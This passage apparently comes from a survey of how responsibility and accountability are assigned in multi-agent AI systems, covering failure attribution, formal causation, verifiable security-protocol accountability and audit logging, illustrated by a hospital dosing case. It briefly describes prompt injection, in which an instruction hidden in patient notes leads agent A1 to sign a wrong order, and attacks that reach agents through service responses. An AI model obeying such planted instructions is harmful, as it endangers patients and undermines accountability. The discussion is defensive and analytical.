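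A score of 53% measures agreement with the experts' label, and experts often disagree. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced engineers marked every step in 289 logs that they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked only 16%, and only one engineer marked 56%. In one example, two analysts disagreed about whether the agents were supposed to search the web first or could start with code. A symbolic formalism would not settle that disagreement, but each analyst could use one to write down the plan they had in mind, and a program could work out what follows from each plan.

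In and colleagues ran each language model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared the ranking with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models by accepting only one answer. That is surely partly right, but their measure also gives partial credit, so the scores are not comparable with earlier ones. They also take the disagreement between a model's runs as a sign that it captures different points of view, but it could equally be noise. Their interpretation would be more convincing if the model's runs disagreed on the same steps as the experts.

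*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The paper wants researchers to restore the system to the moment of the suspected cause, change only that cause and let the system run on. In its analysis of a safety benchmark, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service, but the benchmark used that route in 84.6% of the tasks the paper could classify. The high share of successful attacks therefore doesn't show that agents are especially weak in how they treat such responses.

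Rerunning a system can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script. When tools failed at random 20% of the time, five restored copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run at 20 of the 24 points. The saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. In causal-model terms, the earlier copies ran in a different context, so comparing them with the original would have mixed the effect of any change being tested with the effect of different random numbers.

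### Human judgements of cause and blame

Language models can also answer questions about stories. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) includes actual causation among its counterfactual tasks and describes it as a considerable challenge for models. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, start from 187 stories that psychologists had used in experiments. Most of the stories come with a question about whether one event caused another, and the rest with a question about whether somebody acted intentionally. The answer given by the majority of the experiments' participants counts as correct.

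Six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the majority's answer for 62% to 69% of the stories. The average person did so for 69.6%. That figure is low because the majority's answer counts as correct even when people split 51 to 49 on a story, which marks nearly half of them wrong. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but this scoring problem would affect any model.

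To test how rewording affects models' answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o move 155 stories to new settings, six times each, while keeping the features that matter to the verdict. On the enlarged set of 1,093 stories, four of the six models did slightly worse than on the original questions about causation and two did slightly better, with no change larger than four percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, but a model could reverse its verdict on many stories and keep the same average score. For someone accused of causing harm, it matters more whether all seven versions of a story get the same answer.

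Majority judgements do not always match the formal definitions either. In one story, Janet's job is to oil a machine. Kate knows how to oil it, but that is not her job. Janet forgets, Kate notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Most people said that Kate's inaction caused the breakdown, and it is also a cause under the but-for test. But Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking by normality can rule out her inaction as a cause, as it did for the doctors not assigned to the patient, if the modeller treats stepping in as unusual for her. A learned model that predicts the majority's answer would count her inaction as a cause. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the model is meant to predict people's judgements or to apply a rule consistently.

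### Responsibility learned from driving

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) infers shares of responsibility from real driving data. It starts from a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast vehicles may use up the safety margin between them. This rule does not determine which car should slow down, so the paper assigns each car a share of responsibility. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its preferred action to keep others safe. It uses optimisation to fit the shares to recorded behaviour.

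Suppose two drivers are merging. Both would rather keep their speed, but they must slow by a combined 8 km/h to stay safe. If one slows by 6 km/h and the other by 2, a simple version of the method gives them shares of 3/4 and 1/4. A driver who never gives way gets a share of 0, because the shares describe how much each driver usually gives way rather than how much each should. In Mu and Najib's method, a low share after a crash means that the driver contributed little to the risk, but here it may mean that the driver left the slowing to others.

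The method also depends on what each driver wanted to do, which no sensor records, so someone who slowed down to read a road sign would seem considerate. Still, learned shares could help a symbolic formalism. The 2023 paper proposes using them in forensic analysis, and a record of how drivers usually behave at a junction is the sort of evidence a modeller needs for a ranking by normality.

### The two approaches side by side

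The table compares symbolic formalisms with language models and trained failure finders.

| | Symbolic formalism | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a model of the incident | a log or story, plus labelled failures if it needs training |
| Untidy cases | no verdict until someone has modelled the case | an answer to almost anything |
| Consistency | the same model always gives the same verdict, but another choice of variables may not | answers can vary between runs and wordings |
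| Explanation | a changed case that anyone can check | written reasons that may not be the real ones, or weights on words |
| Dispute | change an equation or a definition and recompute | ask again, or rerun the agents with the step corrected |
| Right answer | whatever follows from the definition | agreement with people's labels or with an inserted error |

Learned models are easier to supply with input than symbolic formalisms. Nobody is going to write equations for every failed run of a team of agents, whereas Duan and colleagues' program processes a log in about 9 milliseconds. It can help find bugs without being right every time. On one set of natural failures, its first choice was correct in only 37% of the logs, but its top three choices included the faulty step in 78%, which gives an engineer a short list to test. Diagnoses can also be useful without a reliable label. When Deng and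 colleagues fed theirs to a system that revises agents' instructions, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

A wrong answer about responsibility harms whoever it names. A system built to return one agent and one step will do so even when two agents each gave an order that was enough to cause the harm and there was no checker to review the orders. A symbolic formalism can report that neither agent could have prevented the harm alone but that they could have together. The hospital can act on that finding, for instance by making one agent responsible for all orders. A learned model could produce the same finding if someone trained or asked it to, but benchmarks that reward naming a single culprit give developers little reason to try.

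The methods' explanations differ more in relevance than in transparency. Duan and colleagues' program is completely transparent, since anyone can list the words that raised an entry's score. But if A1's vendor asks why the program assigned responsibility to A1, the answer might be that the entry contained a fragment of a tool's name. That accurately explains the program's decision but doesn't justify holding A1 responsible. A language model produces relevant reasons, such as "A1 ignored the patient's weight", but they may not be what led to its answer. The witness for a formal verdict is both relevant and accurate, though only about the formal model of the incident.

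### Letting a language model draft the model

Hybrid systems try to combine a language model's coverage with a formal verdict. In HCR-Reasoner, which Zhang and colleagues first released as AC-Reason, a language model lists the events in a story and fills in a form for each one. The form records whether the event was an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether the agent intended it. A fixed procedure then converts the form into a yes or no answer. For Kate, the form records an actual cause that was intended but not sufficient, and the procedure returns yes.

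The method raised GPT-4's score from 67% to 76% on the original stories and from 64% to 72% on the enlarged set. Most of the improvement came from the last stage, since GPT-4 scored only 64% on the enlarged set when it filled in the form and then drew its own conclusion. The comparison favours the hybrid, though, because Zhang and colleagues checked every rewritten story's annotations against the same procedure, so a model that filled in the form perfectly would get all the rewritten stories right. Rewording still lowered scores, as all six models did two to five points worse with the method on the enlarged set than on the original questions about causation.

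The rewording still matters because the language model decides whether an event was an actual cause, and the procedure accepts its answer without checking it. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and call for a more formal symbolic component. In a fuller hybrid, the language model would write only the equations and the facts, and a solver would test the conditions for actual causation.

In the dose example, such a solver would prevent several kinds of error. A language model might stop at the but-for test and conclude that A1's order made no difference, while the solver would apply the whole definition. The solver would also give the same verdict for two descriptions of the accident whenever the language model wrote the same equation for both.

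But the solver accepts whatever equation it receives. Suppose the language model misreads the pharmacy's rule and writes

D = (A1 ∧ A2) ∧ ¬B

so that delivery needs both orders. The harm now depends on each order separately, and the solver correctly calculates a degree of responsibility of 1 for A1 and for A2 instead of 1/2. A wrong fact about whether B blocked the dose would pass through in the same way, and so would a missing variable for the hospital. Wording can also influence the draft. If A2's vendor describes its order as "cancelled as a duplicate", the language model may add a variable for which order the pharmacy filled, and A2's degree falls to 0. The instability has then moved from the verdict to the equations. That is an improvement, because a pharmacist who knows no logic can say whether one order is enough.

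For software agents, someone could also check the draft by running the system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Causal Agent Replay, a method that changes one step, keeps the recorded actions before it and runs the agents forward several times to measure how often the outcome changes. Its developer has validated it only on two artificial causal models. With three agents that each have two options, a hospital could run all eight combinations in a test environment and compare the results with the equation. The mistaken "and" would show up in the first run where only one agent ordered the dose.

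Another proposal combines expert knowledge with numbers learned from data. It uses tractable probabilistic models, which store the joint probabilities of many variables in a form that a program can query quickly. For example, experts could specify that the pharmacy never delivers a blocked order, and the program could estimate from hospital records how often orders that B lets through do harm, then calculate B's blameworthiness. So far, these models mostly handle plain true-or-false statements, without operators for knowledge or duty.

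Such a program can also misjudge the effect of B's choice when it learns from records. Suppose B mostly blocks orders for the sickest patients, who often come to harm whether or not the order is blocked. The records will then show more harm after a block than after a delivery. A program that took this difference as the effect of blocking would give B a blameworthiness of 0 for every wrong order it let through, unless the experts had also specified how B chooses which orders to block.

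## What records and procedures does formal accountability require?

In the dose example, a program can correctly find B responsible for the harm without anyone having to explain that harm to the patient. Accountability adds that obligation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes accountability as a relation between an account-giver and an account-taker, who has the right to demand explanations about some area of the account-giver's work. The account-giver first reports what it did, and the two debate the report. The account-taker then reaches a judgment and may impose a remedy, such as a penalty, compensation or a new rule to prevent a repeat.

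Responsibility does not always bring accountability. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet and marry because somebody left the bus seat between them empty. That person is in a sense responsible for the marriage but doesn't have to answer to anyone for it. A military commander, on the other hand, may have to answer for acts that others committed.

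A review cited by Cranefield and Oren found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations. Computer security researchers use a narrow definition that suits formal proof. It requires that when somebody breaks the rules, the evidence allows a judge to work out who did.

### Verdicts that are fair and complete

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition for security protocols, which are fixed rules for exchanging messages in tasks such as online voting, auctions and contract signing. The judge in their definition is a procedure that reads the evidence and returns a verdict. It must meet two conditions:

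- Fairness: it never blames a party that followed the protocol.
- Completeness: whenever a specified goal fails, such as a correct count of the votes, it blames parties that broke the protocol.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A judge that never blames anyone is fair, and a judge that always blames everyone is complete.

A verdict may also be less specific than a name. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as formulas. In the dose example,

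dis(B) ∧ (dis(A1) ∨ dis(A2))

would mean that B misbehaved and so did at least one of the ordering agents. The strongest level, individual accountability, requires the judge to name at least one party that certainly misbehaved. A verdict of dis(A1) ∨ dis(A2) would not meet it. The hospital could still act on that verdict by suspending both programs, but neither vendor would be likely to pay compensation because of it.

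The evidence available to a judge also limits what it can establish. A voter who sent a ballot can tell that it is missing from the public list, but an outsider cannot know whether she sent one. Graf and colleagues therefore distinguish public judges, which use only evidence open to everyone, from local judges, which participants run with their own private data.

*Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, by Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, offers a rival definition that links a violation to punishment. An online service could meet such a definition by keeping a user's deposit after a violation, even without learning the user's name. This penalty may deter misconduct, but a hospital could not use it to identify which program to repair.

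Küsters and colleagues' definition leaves open which parties a judge should blame for which violation. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) points out that they take the rules for assigning blame as given and design a separate judge for each protocol. It suggests basing the rules on a definition of causation, so that judges do not blame parties for deviations from the protocol that did not help cause the violation.

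### A causal definition that a program can check

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, build causation into the definition itself. A set of parties caused a violation if:

- the violation occurred, and every party in the set deviated from the protocol;
- the violation would still have occurred if all the other deviating parties had followed the protocol;
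- no smaller set within it meets these conditions.

The correct verdict is the list of all such sets. A protocol provides accountability if some procedure always returns this list using only the evidence the protocol leaves behind.

In the dose example, the protocol might tell A1 and A2 to order only correct doses and B to block wrong ones. All three deviated. If only A1 had done so, B would have blocked the order, and the same is true if only A1 and A2 had. If only B had deviated, there would have been no wrong order to let through. But A1 and B were enough together, and so were A2 and B. The correct verdict is therefore

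{{A1, B}, {A2, B}}

which contains the same pairs that stit logic finds actively responsible when all three agents choose at once. Without a checker, the verdict is {{A1}, {A2}}. Each ordering agent is then a cause by itself, so this definition leaves no responsibility gap.

Künnemann and colleagues do not ask the judge to find everyone who deviated, because some deviations leave no trace. For instance, one party may secretly give another a password that neither ever uses.

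The evidence may not support the correct verdict, even when that verdict is clear to someone who knows what happened. In the smallest example, one party sends a value to a second party and to the judge, and the second party forwards its copy to the judge. If the two values differ, either the first party sent different values or the second changed its copy. The judge cannot tell which, so no correct verdict procedure exists. A hospital would face this problem if A1's log entry gave a dose of 400 milligrams and B's entry recorded that A1 had sent it 300.

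The remedy is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The first party must sign its value, and the second must forward the signature. Since the second party cannot forge the first party's signature, a mismatch now shows that the first party sent two different values. The agents had to exchange different messages before the accident to make this possible, because better analysis of the old log could not have shown it.

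Künnemann and colleagues check such protocols automatically by turning the claim of accountability into simpler properties and passing them to Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes claims about security protocols. Checking the repaired version of the small example took 112 seconds on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. They also studied a scheme that lets a tax authority show that it applied the same secret rules to everybody. They extended it to deal with taxpayers who falsely accuse the authority of cheating, and found two ways to make both sides accountable. The proofs took 34 minutes for one and 97 for the other.

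The results depend on which alternatives the definition considers. In another example, a doctor can request the file of another doctor's patient by two routes, directly or with the approval of the chief of medicine. The doctor and the chief collude to make an improper request by the second route. Under the simplest version of the definition, only the doctor is a cause, because the doctor could have made the request directly. To avoid clearing the chief, Künnemann and colleagues compare what happened only with cases in which the monitoring system handles the request by the same route. This again raises the problem of choosing contingencies, and the modeller still has to decide what counts as the same route.

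The original method needed a fixed list of parties. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) replaces the names with variables, so one proof can cover any number of participants. The Tamarin manual gives the example of a database that any manager can leak alone but employees can leak only in pairs. One test blames a manager and another blames two employees. Tamarin turns the claim that these tests provide accountability into 13 properties and proves all of them. The proofs show that every leak matches some test, so somebody must answer for it, and that every blamed party broke the rules, so the tests don't blame an honest one.

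In these models, a party counts as dishonest once an attacker has its secret key. A verdict that Tamarin has proved fair may therefore name a doctor whose key somebody stole. Similarly, if someone hides an instruction in a patient's notes and the AI agent A1 obeys it, A1 signs the wrong order with its own key. Whether A1 broke the protocol depends on whether the protocol required it to ignore instructions in notes.

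### Who has to answer to whom

A security protocol specifies the messages, but a hospital also has to decide who may ask B's operator for an explanation. Research on social and technical systems often uses commitments for this purpose. A commitment has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

C(B, ward, an order arrives, B checks the dose) means that B has committed to the ward to check the dose whenever an order arrives. If B misses a check, the ward can ask B to account for it, but the pharmacy cannot do so under this commitment because B made it only to the ward.

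According to Cranefield and Oren, Chopra and Singh treat accountability as a matter of how each party thinks the other ought to act, which gives the parties a basis for their expectations of one another. Baldoni and colleagues add rules for joining an organisation. An agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it may first state what resources it needs. If it asks for too little and the organisation accepts, the agent is accountable for any resulting failure. For example, an agent that agreed to check doses without asking for patients' weights would be accountable for missing an overdose that depended on weight. This rule is sensible for a vendor that knows its product but harsh on a small supplier that has to accept the hospital's terms.

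Later work by Baldoni and colleagues specifies when one agent may demand an account from another. The account must be a sequence of events, and an agent in charge of a larger task assembles its account from those of the agents below it. They implemented this on JaCaMo, a platform for building multi-agent systems. Cranefield and Oren think commitments and a single report are not enough when the agents belong to different organisations, because the parties may need to argue about plans and rules they do not share.

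They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A delivery robot arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why. It gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle not on its map. Its rules let it request a new map only if the old one was at least a day out of date, and the map was two hours old. The operator changes the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance so the mapping drones can fly more often. A few days later several drones fail, and the operator has to explain to a supervisor why nobody consulted a technician. A list of events would have shown the delay, but the operator found the faulty rule only by asking follow-up questions.

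### Testing a design before an accident

In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) use causal models to check whether a design leaves somebody accountable. They translate existing definitions of accountability into patterns of arrows between variables. In one pattern, an arrow runs from a person or company to the outcome, perhaps through a machine, and a second arrow runs from the same person or company to whoever can demand an explanation. If there is no path from a party's conduct to the outcome, that party cannot be accountable for it.

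Their example is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. They compare a car whose driver can always take over, one whose software can override the driver, and one whose driver has no control. Accountability is clearest in the last design, because it rules out the driver. They observe that a company might prefer to keep a human involved because this makes its own accountability less clear. But clear accountability does not guarantee safety, because a driver with no control cannot brake when the software fails.

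The equations in this example do not fit the crash. Volvo said that its emergency brake would have prevented the collision and that Uber, which was testing its own software, had turned the brake off. The model uses one variable for both Uber's control of the software and its control of the brake. When that variable is true, the brake is off but the software steers the car clear. A crash can happen only when the variable is false and Volvo itself has not enabled the brake, so the model makes Volvo a but-for cause of every crash it allows. With separate variables for Uber's turning off the brake and for the software's response, the model can represent the events that Volvo described, and Volvo is no longer a cause.

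Kacianka and Pretschner say only people and legal entities, such as companies, can be accountable. On this view A1, A2 and B cannot be accountable, and the model needs variables for the hospital and the vendors. Cranefield and Oren instead want software agents to give and demand accounts. A hospital can combine the two views by having B supply the account and B's vendor bear the consequences.

A causal model can also show which data a log doesn't need to include. To measure how the car's software affected its path, an investigator also needs to know what Uber decided or what the emergency brake did, but doesn't need both. This could justify storing less sensitive data, though a log trimmed to answer one question may be useless for answering another.

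### Questioning the program

After an accident, an investigator may be able to query the program that made the decisions. *Put the Car on the Stand* (Judson et al., 2023) presents a method for this, modeled on cross-examination in court. The method translates the program into a logical formula that covers its possible inputs. The investigator asks what the program would do in the actual situation or an altered one, and a solver finds the answer by searching for values that make a formula true. The investigator then uses the answer to choose the next question. The paper demonstrates the method on a car crash.

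A useful question about B would be whether, with everything else as logged, it would have blocked this order at any patient weight. If the solver proves that no such weight exists, B's decision did not depend on the patient's weight. Running a copy of B with different patient weights could suggest this but would cover only the weights the investigator tried. The solver is much better suited to ordinary code than to a large language model, because a formula for the model would have to include billions of learned numbers.

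### The chain behind an agent's action

An AI agent's decision program is also only one link in a chain. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain as running from user to agent, skill, tool and service. For example, a nurse asks A1 to treat a patient's pain. A1 loads a prescribing skill, which is a reusable package of instructions or code. The skill calls an ordering tool, which sends the order to the pharmacy's service. If the dose is wrong, a log that covers only the tool and the service shows where the order went but not whether the nurse, A1 or the skill chose the dose.

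Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves such chains. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain, and attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered. If the log has all five links for A1's order and for A2's but only two for B's decision, completeness is 2/3 and depth is 4. Both scores look fairly good even though the missing links concern B, the only agent that could have prevented the harm on its own.

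B's conduct is also easy to miss because it was an omission. If the log has no entry for B, B may have examined the order and let it through, crashed, or never received it. Nian and colleagues recognise a similar ambiguity about whole phases of an agent's work, and suggest that logs may need to mark when each phase starts and ends. A checker should likewise record every order it passes or blocks.

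A log cannot always show whether an agent complied with a rule. If the rule is "block any dose above the limit for the patient's weight" and no entry contains the weight, Nian and colleagues' check returns "undecidable". *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) similarly accepts that "We do not know" may be the best available answer in a complex environment. A fair judge must be able to give this answer, because otherwise it would have to guess whom to blame.

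Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three of their own tools. One found 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical, though this is only indirect evidence about the quality of the projects' records. Another checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Keeping good records can therefore add little delay, but this tool mainly recorded the agent that made the call, not the full chain behind it.

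The third tool is for cases where the log is missing. It hides statistical signals in each agent's text and later uses them to identify which agent wrote which part. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 21% to 25%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so unless the test used a stricter measure, this score is too low to support a verdict against anyone. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

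They also grade how well a log resists tampering. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links that follow it. Signatures also let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it. Neither method shows that an entry was true when the agent wrote it, since B could sign "dose checked" without checking the dose.

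Keeping a complete chain of records is harder when the links belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If the vendor of the two ordering agents, B's vendor and the pharmacy each keep their own log, an investigator needs a shared order number to match the entries, and signatures to settle any disagreement between them. Combining such partial records into a joint verdict is an open problem, according to Nian and colleagues.

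### What the hospital must record

The definitions of responsibility need different facts about the dose example, and a log can supply only some of them.

| To establish | The log must hold | The hospital must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cause and degree of responsibility | both orders, B's decision, the delivery, and which order the pharmacy filled | the pharmacy's rule for delivering and blocking |
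| Ability to prevent the harm | the time of each order and of B's decision | what each agent was able to do, and whether B's block worked |
| Blameworthiness | the information B had when it decided | how often similar orders do harm, and what blocking costs |
| Knowledge | B's exact input, including any missing fields | what a careful checker would have looked up |
| Intention | the agent's version, settings and written reasoning | tests on a copy of the agent |
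| Duty | the instructions and roles in force at that moment | the hospital's plan and contracts |
| Accountability | signed messages and the full chain behind each action | who may demand an account, and from whom |

An ordinary log of orders and deliveries might be enough for the first row. B's exact input is harder to keep because it may contain the patient's entire notes. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with privacy rules that limit how much data an organisation stores. As a compromise, the hospital could keep the notes in the patient's record and log only a digital fingerprint of them. An investigator could then check whether any notes the hospital later produces are the ones B received.

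The law requires less than the table does. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it does not expressly require a hospital to keep the exact input to a dose checker. Under the original timetable, these duties would apply to uses such as recruitment from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

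The EU's new Product Liability Directive may give vendors a stronger reason to keep good records. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
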